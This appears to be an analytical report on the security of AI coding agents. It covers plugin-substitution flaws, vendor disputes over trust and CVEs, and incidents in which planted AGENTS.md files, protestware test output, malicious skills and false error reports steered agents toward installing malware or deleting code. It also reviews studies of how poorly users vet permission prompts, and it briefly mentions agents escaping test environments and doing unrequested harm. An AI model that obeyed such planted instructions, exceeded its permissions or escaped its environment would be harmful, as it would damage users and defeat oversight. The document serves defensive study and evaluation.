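- **September.** AIR Security published its findings and reported no fix for Copilot. Digital Matters could not find one in Copilot's public list of changes on 27 September.

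As of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE number and none of the vendors had published an advisory, so it had no official severity score. "High severity" is AIR Security's own rating, and the company sells protection against malicious plugins. Still, there is good reason to believe the core finding, because OpenAI's public notes for Codex 0.146.0 list a new check on plugin versions, as one would expect if the check had been missing. The notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 don't mention such a check, so the evidence for Claude Code is AIR Security's account of what Anthropic told it. Anyone who reads release notes to decide how urgently to update would have had no reason to hurry.

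The attacks on Copilot, Cursor and Kiro relied on planted text that got the model to write a file. Plugin4Shell doesn't need this, because the substitution happens while ordinary software is installing the plugin. Better training against prompt injection therefore wouldn't help, and a classifier that reviews the agent's tool calls wouldn't catch the substitution, because the model makes no tool call for it to review.

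The flaws in Claude Code's startup could also be exploited without involving the model, but the user first had to open a stranger's project. With the plugin flaw, an organisation could review a plugin, pin the reviewed version, install it from a marketplace it trusted, and still receive different code. GitHub's documentation had described pinned plugins as unaffected by later changes in the repository.

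AIR Security argues that marketplaces can't fully solve the problem, because the agent installs the code that a pin refers to. Digital Matters advises that, until the vendor fixes the agent, organisations should control who can add plugin sources and know which repositories their pins refer to. Fewer people could then carry out the attack, but the organisation would still have to trust those who could.

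### When the user has already trusted the project

Vendors agree that an agent shouldn't run a project's code before the user accepts the project, but they disagree about what counts as a flaw after that.

One view is that if a user accepts a project as trusted and it then does harm, the user misjudged the project and the agent worked as designed. A developer who trusts a project normally intends to build and test it, which runs its code anyway. Google made a similar argument when it lowered the severity of two sandbox findings in Antigravity. Kwon, a developer, reports in *It's not a bug, it's spec* that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all declined to issue CVEs for a flaw that lets planted text rewrite an agent's list of connected services. They said that changing the file "requires explicit user permission". Kwon replies that, in practice, installing the editor often counts as this permission.

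Phoenix Security, which sells vulnerability management, had a similar argument with Anthropic. Claude Code skips the trust question when it runs without a person present, and Anthropic confirmed that this is intentional. With nobody there to answer, the question would only stop the job. Phoenix Security objects that automated jobs are where an attacker is most likely to have influenced the project's settings. Anthropic compared the disputed feature to a long-standing one in Git that also runs a program named in the settings. Phoenix Security points out that Git's feature has led to seven CVEs since 2020, and that Git's developers have since added checks that Claude Code lacks.

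AWS's *CVE-2026-5429* (2026) disclosed that a malicious colour theme in a project could run code in Kiro. AWS issued a CVE and a fix even though the attack worked only if the user trusted the project when asked. Two weeks earlier, it had issued a CVE for a flaw that let a malicious project run code as soon as the user opened it, described in AWS's *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026). AWS told users not to open untrusted projects until they could update.

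Vendors can also respond differently to the same report. In July 2026, the security company Wiz announced GhostApproval, a flaw that let a malicious project bypass the approval step in six coding assistants. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* names Amazon, Cursor and Google as the makers that had rated it high or critical and fixed it.

Vendors who treat trust as decisive are right that an agent needs some freedom to run a trusted project's code, since it couldn't test a repair otherwise. But the trust question is a poor safeguard to rely on alone. The user answers it once, before the agent has read anything, and often says yes because they want help understanding an unfamiliar project. They may reasonably expect the project's tests to run, but hardly anyone would expect a colour theme to run a program, or trusting a folder to let the agent rewrite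 its own permissions.

An agent working in a trusted project may also read planted text from outside it, such as on a web page or in a bug report that the user has never seen. If that text leads the agent to change the settings, the user's trust in the project is irrelevant. AWS's approach handles these cases better because its test is whether the user agreed to the specific action.

The dispute makes CVE counts a bad way to compare agents, because a company that counts fewer things as flaws will have a shorter list, whatever the quality of its software. AWS's bulletins list at least three CVEs from 2026 for Kiro, including one for behaviour to which another vendor might have declined to assign a CVE.

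### What a vulnerability report establishes

An advisory with a fix is strong evidence that particular versions had a flaw, because the vendor knows its own code and has good reason to deny a flaw that isn't there. Unlike most evidence about prompt injection, an advisory also lets users check whether their own machine still has the flaw, by comparing the affected versions with the one installed.

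The evidence is weaker on whether an attack would have worked from start to finish. For Copilot, Cursor and Kiro, the model first had to follow the planted text, and the advisories don't report how often it did. Cursor's advisory explicitly describes the harm as following if an attacker combines the flaw with a separate prompt injection. A flaw is much less dangerous if the model follows such text once in a thousand attempts than if it does so every other time, but the CVSS scores could be identical.

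None of this shows how often anyone exploited the flaws. CVE records often include an assessment of exploitation from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The assessments for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code list it as "none", but CISA made them too early to reflect any attacks that followed disclosure. It entered those for Cursor and Claude Code on the day the flaws became public, and the history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) suggests that it assessed the Copilot flaw within about a day.

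Some databases add a forecast called EPSS, which CVEfeed defines as the estimated probability that someone will observe exploitation of a flaw in the next 30 days. STAR Labs lists a value of about 2.6% for the Copilot flaw. This is the estimated chance of anyone observing exploitation anywhere in that period, not the share of Copilot users at risk of an attack. The estimate changes daily.

ITPro reports no evidence that attackers had used GhostApproval, and the same may be true of most of the flaws described here. This is only mildly reassuring, because a changed setting can look like the user's own choice, and many victims would therefore have no reason to report anything.

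The number of published flaws also depends on how hard people look, so a product with none may simply have had less scrutiny. *Takedown* (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents and found 15 security issues, which made it possible to run arbitrary commands in five of the agents without user approval.

A confirmed fix protects only people running a version that contains it. People who update by hand may keep using an old release for months, and a new release can reintroduce an old flaw, as happened with Claude Code's startup.

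## Incidents on real machines

An incident is an attack that someone tried on other people's computers, whereas a vulnerability report shows that an attack could work against certain versions of a product. The agent's part in these incidents varies a great deal, although news coverage tends to group them together as attacks on AI agents. In some, planted text manipulates the agent. In others, malware that is already running uses an installed agent as a tool. In a third kind, an attacker alters or imitates an agent's software to get a harmful program installed, and the agent itself does nothing.

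The difference matters because training a model to resist planted instructions helps only when someone is trying to manipulate it.

| Incident | The agent's role | Known reach | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q coding assistant, July 2025 | Intended tool of the attacker's code | Users who installed version 1.84.0 | None, because the code failed |
| Nx programming packages, August 2025 | Tool for malware already running | Roughly 1,700 to 2,200 accounts | Stolen credentials and exposed private code |
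| Add-ons for the OpenClaw agent, early 2026 | Manipulated by the add-on's instructions | Hundreds of malicious add-ons | No reliable count of infected machines |
| Cline coding agent, February 2026 | Product altered | Users who installed it during about eight hours | An unrequested program installed |
| Cursor agent on a Mac, April 2026 | Ran malware for a deceived user | One reported machine | A password stealer ran |
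| jqwik testing library, May 2026 | Target of attempted manipulation | Unknown | Unverified complaints of lost work |
| Online software company, September 2026 | Reportedly hijacked, by unclear means | One company | Stolen credentials and a worm in about 100 code repositories |
| Instruction file in a Downloads folder, October 2026 | Manipulated | One machine | None, because monitoring software stopped the installation |
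| Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, October 2026 | Product altered | At most 5,000 users | Attacker's login key added, but remote login blocked on most machines |

### Agents that read planted instructions

Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reported the clearest case of manipulation. *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes how the company's software stopped an agent from installing a known malicious package on a customer's computer. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file, a text file in which developers leave standing instructions for agents. The file was in the Downloads folder, where the agent had started its session. Forever Security says it stopped the installation before any code ran, and nobody knew how the file got there.

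It suggests that a website put the file there. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried Forever Security's demonstration page in several browsers with default settings. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking, though they showed a download notice. Brave asked first. A website could therefore have planted the file on this customer's machine, but there is no evidence that one did.

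*AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only if the folder is trusted, and that using Codex in Downloads is enough to make that folder trusted. The user's trust then extends to files that arrive later. Forever Security concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its folder's instruction file is working as designed. That conclusion is too lenient on the vendors, because a harness could ask the user again whenever an instruction file appears or changes in a trusted folder.

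Forever Security also tested the customer's file on an isolated virtual machine, where Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts, though most attempts used a harmless program in place of the real package. That rate comes from laboratory tests of one file and doesn't measure how often such files reach real computers. The tests showed that the agent changed its own settings before installing anything, and that the change would affect every later Codex session on the computer, so someone who blocks the installation still has to check the settings. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) advises removing unknown entries, renewing the agent's login credentials, and never starting an agent in Downloads.

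It is unclear how much the file would have harmed the customer. David notes that the campaign behind the package delivers malware to Windows computers, but the planted file relied on a macOS program.

The case of jqwik, a library for testing Java programs, is closer to the test-repair example. On 25 May 2026, its maintainer, Johannes Link, released version 1.10.0, which told AI agents, in the output of every test run, to delete the project's jqwik tests and code. People using an ordinary terminal wouldn't have seen the instruction, but an agent reading the output would. *Protestware for coding agents* (2026) reports that a user noticed the instruction two days later in an automatic update and checked that it matched the published source code.

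Link, who considers generative AI unethical, did this on purpose. The release notes partly disclosed it by strongly discouraging the use of the new version with coding agents, but few people read the notes for a routine update to a testing library. Version 1.10.1 soon replaced the instruction to delete code with one telling agents not to use the library and to ignore its test results, as *When the maintainer is the attacker* explains. It also made the text visible by default, with an option to hide it.

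The evidence of harm is thin. The Executive Brief's *Jqwik’s May 25 stdout order wiped bot-made tests* reports the deletion as fact in its headline, but it cites only the titles of complaints on the project's website, one of which alleged the loss of months of work. Nobody appears to have verified these complaints. In *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding*, Vermeer judged the practical impact limited because some agents noticed the instruction and ignored it. Vermeer works for Snyk, which sells security tools for developers and would benefit from a more alarming conclusion, so this assessment is more credible.

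A sandbox would not have stopped an agent that obeyed, because the tests and code were in the workspace. Most developers could have restored them from version control.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and can extend with skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that the agent loads for particular kinds of task. In early 2026, attackers published malicious skills on ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw skills. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign called ClawHavoc, whose skills directed agents to download and run a program that steals browser passwords, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

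The security company Koi identified 341 of these skills. Trend Micro, another security company, found a largely overlapping set that spread Atomic Stealer, a password-stealing program for Macs that criminals can rent. ClawHub had removed them from its marketplace by the time Trend Micro wrote, but copies remained in its online code repository and on other skill sites. Removing a skill from a catalogue also does not remove it from machines that already have it.

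*ClawHub supply chain attack* counted about 6,880 downloads of nine malicious skills from a single attacker by 1 February 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of victims because one person can download a skill several times, an automated scanner can download it without running it, and a model can refuse to follow its instructions.

These skills manipulated agents differently from jqwik. An agent has no reason to obey instructions in test output, but it is meant to follow skills. Even a model that perfectly ignored instructions in ordinary data would therefore follow a malicious skill unless it recognised the requested action as harmful.

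Trent reports the most damaging of these cases, which Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, described in September 2026. An attacker hijacked an active session with an AI coding assistant at an online software company, and the assistant recommended a malicious package. Once installed, the package stole credentials and source code. The attacker then released a worm, a self-copying program, which spread through about 100 internal code repositories. Trent doesn't make clear whether the attacker hijacked the session with planted text or by taking over an account, so this case is weak evidence about prompt injection specifically.

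In the summer 2026 escapes from AI companies' test environments, one of which Trent also describes, the models were working on tasks their testers had set. No attacker had planted instructions to redirect them, so these were not injection cases.

### A user who passes on the attacker's request

On 23 April 2026, the security company Field Effect detected a Cursor agent on a Mac downloading and running Atomic Stealer. According to OffSeq's *AMOS Stealer delivered via Cursor AI agent session*, the attacker had deceived the agent's user into asking for the download, which would mean the incident was not an injection. Field Effect linked the site that supplied the program to an earlier campaign of fake troubleshooting guides for Claude Code.

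In Anthropic's February exercise, an employee gave Claude Code a malicious prompt in much the same way. Criminals used this approach in the Mac case. The stealer collected passwords, SSH keys and browser data, and sent them out within two minutes. That left little time for anyone to notice and intervene, so limiting what the agent could download or where its programs could send data would have been more useful than an alert.

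### Malware that uses an installed agent

Nx is a tool for building large software projects. On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of eight Nx packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The attacker had stolen a token for publishing packages by exploiting a flaw that Nx introduced on 21 August in an automated process on its code-hosting site. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* shows that the Nx team tried to undo the change on 22 August, but the flawed version remained accessible.

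npm removed the malicious packages a little over four hours after the first one appeared. By then, they had also reached some people who hadn't chosen to update, because an Nx extension for Visual Studio Code installed them automatically.

The compromised Nx npm packages ran malware during installation. The malware stole access tokens, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets, then published the stolen data in new public repositories under the victims' accounts. It also looked for AI agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon on the computer and used them to search for sensitive files, according to Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*. StepSecurity calls this the first known case of malware using developers' AI tools in this way.

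The harm was real, but counts of it vary:

- Hive Pro's *s1ngularity Nx Supply Chain Attack* gives more than 1,700 users and over 6,700 exposed private repositories.
- *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025) gives 2,180 accounts and 7,200 repositories.
- BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack uses AI tools to compromise Nx developer package* cites the security company Wiz, which found over 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 leaked files.

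Some of the difference may come from a second wave on 28 August, when attackers used credentials leaked in the first. None of these figures separates what the agents found from what the malware collected by itself. The malware was already running with the developers' rights when it called on the AI assistants, and it could have stolen many of the same credentials without them. The subtitle of *The s1ngularity npm Attack* is therefore wrong to claim that 2,180 developers "got hacked by their own AI assistants".

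The agents gave the attacker a more flexible way to search because a model can follow a description of what to look for. But the main remedies were ordinary security measures. The Nx team revoked its publishing tokens within about an hour of npm removing the packages, and victims had to replace their stolen credentials.

A month earlier, an attacker had tried to use Amazon Q, AWS's coding assistant, to destroy data. Someone claiming responsibility told 404 Media that they had proposed a change to the public code of Amazon Q's extension for Visual Studio Code on 13 July and received administrator credentials, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt*. AWS included the attacker's code in version 1.84.0, released on 17 July. The code instructed the assistant to delete data from customers' computers, according to McLaughlin's *AWS Took its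 Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*.

According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an access token with excessive permissions let an attacker add code that AWS's systems then released automatically. The code contained a syntax error, so it couldn't run. AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew the release and published a clean version, 1.85.0.

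In the Amazon Q incident, the attacker's instructions to the model came inside the extension's own program, not in a document or web page the agent read. If the code had worked, the attacker would already have been running code on the user's computer and using the agent to do damage. The incident therefore belongs in the same category as Nx, although the attacker aimed to destroy rather than steal. SC Media nevertheless calls it a prompt injection, because the attacker had written instructions for the model.

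Malware can also use an agent to stay on a machine. Trent reports that some variants of the Shai-Hulud worm change the settings of AI tools so that the malware starts again with the next session. Removing the original package doesn't undo the change.

### Altered and imitated products

Cline is a coding agent that runs from the command line or inside a code editor. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of its command-line package. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) explains that the only change was an added installation step that installed OpenClaw. OpenClaw is a legitimate agent, but it has wide access to the computer, and these users hadn't asked for it.

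The altered version was available for about eight hours. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline released a clean version, revoked the token and switched to publishing with short-lived credentials. Cline's extensions for Visual Studio Code and JetBrains were unaffected.

The Cline agent played no active part on users' machines. *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw* traces the stolen token to an automated process that used AI to sort incoming bug reports. Cline had already removed that process because it was vulnerable, but hadn't revoked the token, so users were still exposed to misuse of the company's publishing credentials. An AI that reads strangers' bug reports is an obvious target for injection, so the attack may have begun with a manipulated agent on Cline's side.

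The altered Claude Code extension was more dangerous. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, a malicious copy of Anthropic's extension was available in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026, from 2:27am to 1:35pm Pacific time, and affected at most 5,000 users. Anthropic did not develop the malicious version. The notice first named version 2.1.313, and Bot Mutiny's *Cursor Says Malicious Claude Code Extension on Its Marketplace Tried to Install* (2026) reports that it later added 2.1.312.

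The extension sent the attacker details about the computer, such as the user's name and folder locations. It also tried to set up a backdoor, a hidden way to log in later, by adding the attacker's SSH key and opening a connection to the attacker's server. Cursor says the login would have failed on most machines, because the attacker had made programming errors and the extension lacked the administrator rights needed to turn on the computer's SSH service. The attacker's key and the programs meant to keep the connection open could remain after the user uninstalled the extension.

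Cursor removed the extension, shut down the marketplace, replaced its keys and rebuilt the service. It also had the attacker's server taken offline and published tools for cleaning infected computers. It advised affected users to replace any credentials the attacker might have reached.

Claude Code's classifier would normally block an agent that tried to add a stranger's SSH key, but it could not stop this attack because the extension was an ordinary program that made the change directly. The limit on administrator rights did help, as it would against any malware. Worryingly, the attackers' own mistakes also limited both this attack and the one on Amazon Q. The confirmed damage was small partly because of luck, and a more careful attacker could have done far more with the same access.

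Criminals also imitate AI products without tampering with the real ones. Pillar Security's *AI coding tools under fire* lists such campaigns, including a fake Cursor extension tied to the theft of $500,000 in cryptocurrency in July 2025, and fake AI assistants for Visual Studio Code with more than 1.5 million downloads. These campaigns used only the familiar name of an AI product, a trick that works with any popular software.

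### Tenet's "agentjacking" test

In June 2026, Tenet Security, which specialises in protecting AI agents, announced what it called a new class of attack. The attack uses Sentry, a service that collects reports of errors in developers' programs. Some developers connect an agent to Sentry so that the agent can fix the errors. Websites that use Sentry contain a public identifier for submitting reports, so an outsider can submit a false report. Tenet found that an agent asked to fix the errors might follow instructions in the false report and run the attacker's code.

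This was a researchers' test, and Tenet did not report any criminal use of the attack. Tenet found at least 2,388 organisations with valid identifiers, confirmed that the attack could work against more than 100 real targets, and measured an 85% success rate across popular agents (Muncaster, 2026, *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*).

The largest figure, Tenet's count of 2,388 exposed organisations, is the least informative. Tenet counted an organisation as exposed if its Sentry identifier accepted reports from outsiders, but Sentry makes these identifiers public on purpose, and the count could include organisations that have never used an AI agent. For the attack to succeed, the organisation must also connect an agent to Sentry, someone must ask that agent to work on the errors, and the agent must read and follow the false report without being stopped by a permission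 prompt or sandbox.

The figure of more than 100 targets is much better evidence because each target had a confirmed result, not just a public identifier. But dividing 100 by 2,388 doesn't give the rate of vulnerable organisations unless Tenet tried the attack on all of them or on a random sample. The 85% comes from tests on agents that received the false report, so multiplying it by 2,388 would be meaningless.

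Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* describes how researchers scanned 6,214 company domains for files that websites publish for AI systems to read. On 120 sites, these files referred to code packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of these names, published packages that would contact their server when run, and received the first connection within an hour.

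Here the websites' owners had made an honest mistake, and the researchers planted no instructions on the sites. The result is evidence that machines outside a laboratory will run code a stranger has just published. But security scanners also download and run new packages automatically, so a response to the server doesn't by itself prove that an agent ran the code or that a user's computer was involved.

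### Why there is no reliable rate

The published figures don't include the number of agent sessions that encountered planted instructions or the number that followed them, so they can't be used to calculate how often agents follow such instructions. They also omit the total number of sessions, which is needed to estimate a user's overall risk. SC Media reported more than 964,000 installations of Amazon Q's extension, but that figure covers every installation since the product's launch, not the number of people who received version 1.84.0. The malicious code did not run for anyone who received that version.

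Many cases probably never become public. A user whose agent deletes files or changes a setting may assume the model made a mistake, and a theft may leave no visible trace. Forever Security noticed the file in the Downloads folder only because the customer had installed its software, which recognised a package already known to be malicious. Attacks on people without such monitoring are much less likely to be recorded.

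Vendors can understate an incident at first. On 23 July 2025, six days after the altered version of Amazon Q came out, AWS said that someone had attempted "a potentially unapproved code modification" and that it had not affected any end users. Two days later, AWS updated the bulletin to confirm that it had distributed malicious code to customers. No customer seems to have lost data, so the first statement was right about the damage, but someone who read only that version wouldn't have known that the code was still on their computer.

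Security companies have the opposite incentive, because alarming findings help sell their products. This more often affects which number they put first and what they count than whether they invent incidents. Forever Security says that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder. Its customers are companies, so one could count even if only a few of its employees do this. In its summary for executives, Forever Security describes the same finding as half of companies having employees who run these assistants, a different and much less surprising claim. KIberblick points out that nobody has independently checked Forever Security's figures.

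Definitions can change a result even more. Trent cites a Snyk study in which about 13.4% of the skills examined had at least one critical problem, and a later analysis that confirmed 157 malicious skills among nearly 100,000, or about 0.16%. The first figure is more than 80 times the second, but it includes skills with exposed passwords and other flaws that an honest developer could create by accident. Neither figure is the chance that a user will install a malicious skill, since popular skills account for far more installations than obscure ones.

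Statements against a source's own interests deserve more weight. Cursor and AWS both admitted distributing malicious code, and Snyk's employee played down the jqwik case. In the Downloads case, other people could confirm that npm had removed the package and that browsers could save such a file, but the central claim, that a customer's agent followed the file, comes only from Forever Security.

Even a complete list of public incidents would not give a rate unless we knew what share of victims come forward. Ten public cases would mean ten victims if everyone reported them, but 1,000 if only one in a hundred did. The companies that run the agents can measure this better. Microsoft could detect the Cline incident as a rise in OpenClaw installations because it already collected data from many computers. Anthropic's scanner and classifier process similar evidence about planted text and blocked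 actions, so counting scanner warnings and checking a sample of the sessions that followed them would be a better start than compiling another list of incidents.

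## How well people review an agent's requests

A permission prompt protects users only if they refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. It blames approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Many users also avoid the prompts by setting broad allow rules or using bypass mode. In June 2026, nearly half of command-line users had an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had either used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. The approval rate excludes commands that ran this way because users were never prompted about them.

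### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness

Most of an agent's requests are harmless, so a good reviewer should approve most of them. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. Someone who approves 97% refuses 30 requests in a thousand, and the dangerous one may or may not be among them.

Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they can be critical when they pay attention. But people have more reasons to reject a plan than a command, most of them unrelated to danger. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned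 a risky or destructive command.

To find out whether people catch dangerous requests, someone has to show them requests already known to be dangerous and count the refusals.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm.

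The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's counts also show how the decisions overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers rarely caught commands that auto mode's classifier missed. They refused only 5.2% of the commands it allowed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0%, with auto mode alone, to 89.6%.

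Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so these figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people as they tire. If testers who clicked quickly tended to reach the dangerous prompt later, that would account for part of the drop.

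### From paid testers to working developers

The testers may have approved more requests than they would have on their own computers, because the code wasn't theirs and they could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment would do lasting damage. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas an attacker would want a request to look like part of the job.

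Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to support making auto mode the default. The company does not report how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless requests in the study. This omission matters because a reviewer who refused every request would have caught every dangerous command.

Still, the difference is too large for a modest bias to explain. Even if working developers caught such commands three times as often as the testers did, they would catch only about 41% of them, less than half of auto mode's rate. The result is good evidence that the average user clicking through prompts is a weak safeguard, but much weaker evidence about how well someone who reads every request would do.

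### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts whose holders had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 0 meant a reversible change within the workspace, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

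In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode led to 63 harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, despite the equal number of harmful sessions. This could happen if, for example, a blocked command made the systems more likely to flag a session.

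Users also chose their own mode. Those working on live systems, where mistakes would do more damage in any mode, may prefer to approve actions by hand, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions or report checking the model's grades against human ones. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but adds little to it, and it doesn't separate injection from an agent's own overeagerness.

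### Independent experiments

In two studies by researchers outside the AI companies, people reviewed requests better than Anthropic's testers did, but still approved many they should have refused.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them malicious. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the malicious requests and 91.7% of the legitimate ones, so they could partly tell the two kinds apart.

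Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to review every action approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. Nearly a third of these approvals were for a phone call to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. Without that call, the rate falls to about 32%.

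| Study | Bad requests shown to each person | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 per session, sometimes after 50 or more other prompts | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 55.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 40.3% |

People approved a much larger share of the bad requests in the study where such requests were rare. The studies also differed in who took part and what the agent asked for, so rarity may not be the whole explanation. But planted requests are probably rarer in everyday work than in any of these experiments, so the two lower approval rates likely understate how often people would approve them in practice.

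People do even worse when they aren't asked to make a decision. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants completed tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. With a single warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual. A reminder beside every reply raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work when the output looked suspicious raised it to 25%. Technical experts did no better than other participants. The paper gives conflicting sizes for the three groups, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding that most people noticed nothing.

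### Habituation

People respond less and less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. Security researchers studied it long before AI agents existed. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) cites a 2013 study in which users of the Chrome browser clicked through 70.2% of warnings about a website's security certificate. That figure has the same weakness as Anthropic's approval rate, because many of those warnings concern legitimate websites with a technical fault. Hossain and colleagues cite the same study for a more hopeful finding, that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design.

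*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it followed the same 400 people over time as they reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to public projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people did not rise over the same period. The study can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would justify more approvals. Even in the latest tenth, reviewers approved fewer than half of the changes, so repetition doesn't necessarily lead people to accept everything.

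Developers report something similar about permission prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

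Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use alone doesn't seem to explain it.

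### What reviewers can see

Even an attentive user can't judge a request if the prompt leaves out necessary information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval of everything, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. A user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves every command in the script.

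In the test-repair example, the developer has a fair chance of refusing an edit that plainly turns off the permission prompts. If the agent instead asks to run a script that makes the same change, the developer would have to read the script to see that it turns them off.

Hossain and colleagues found that adding the exact details of the action reduced unsafe approvals from 55% to 43.3%. Adding the user's original instructions and a full history of the agent's steps reduced them to 32.5%. A fourth design presented the same facts as a statement of the action's overall consequence, and unsafe approvals fell to 24.2%, though the drop from 32.5% could be due to chance.

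People did better with the consequence statement but took about twice as long, with a median decision time of 33.2 seconds compared with 16.3 seconds for the conventional prompt. At that pace, reviewing 100 prompts would take nearly an hour, and few developers would keep spending that long on each one.

A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants using a new interface found errors faster and felt surer of their answers, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent and were often highly confident even when they missed its hidden defects.

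### Asking less often

If users' attention is limited, a harness might protect them better by asking for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a harness that asks five times a day can be safer than one that asks five hundred times, because the user still reads each request. Someone must then decide which actions need approval, and people don't fully agree on which ones are risky. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

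Letting users set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help them block actions they didn't request. Yan had 35 participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When asked about unrequested actions, they approved 66.8% of them. Overall, they blocked fewer unrequested actions than people who reviewed each action individually, yet felt just as much in control.

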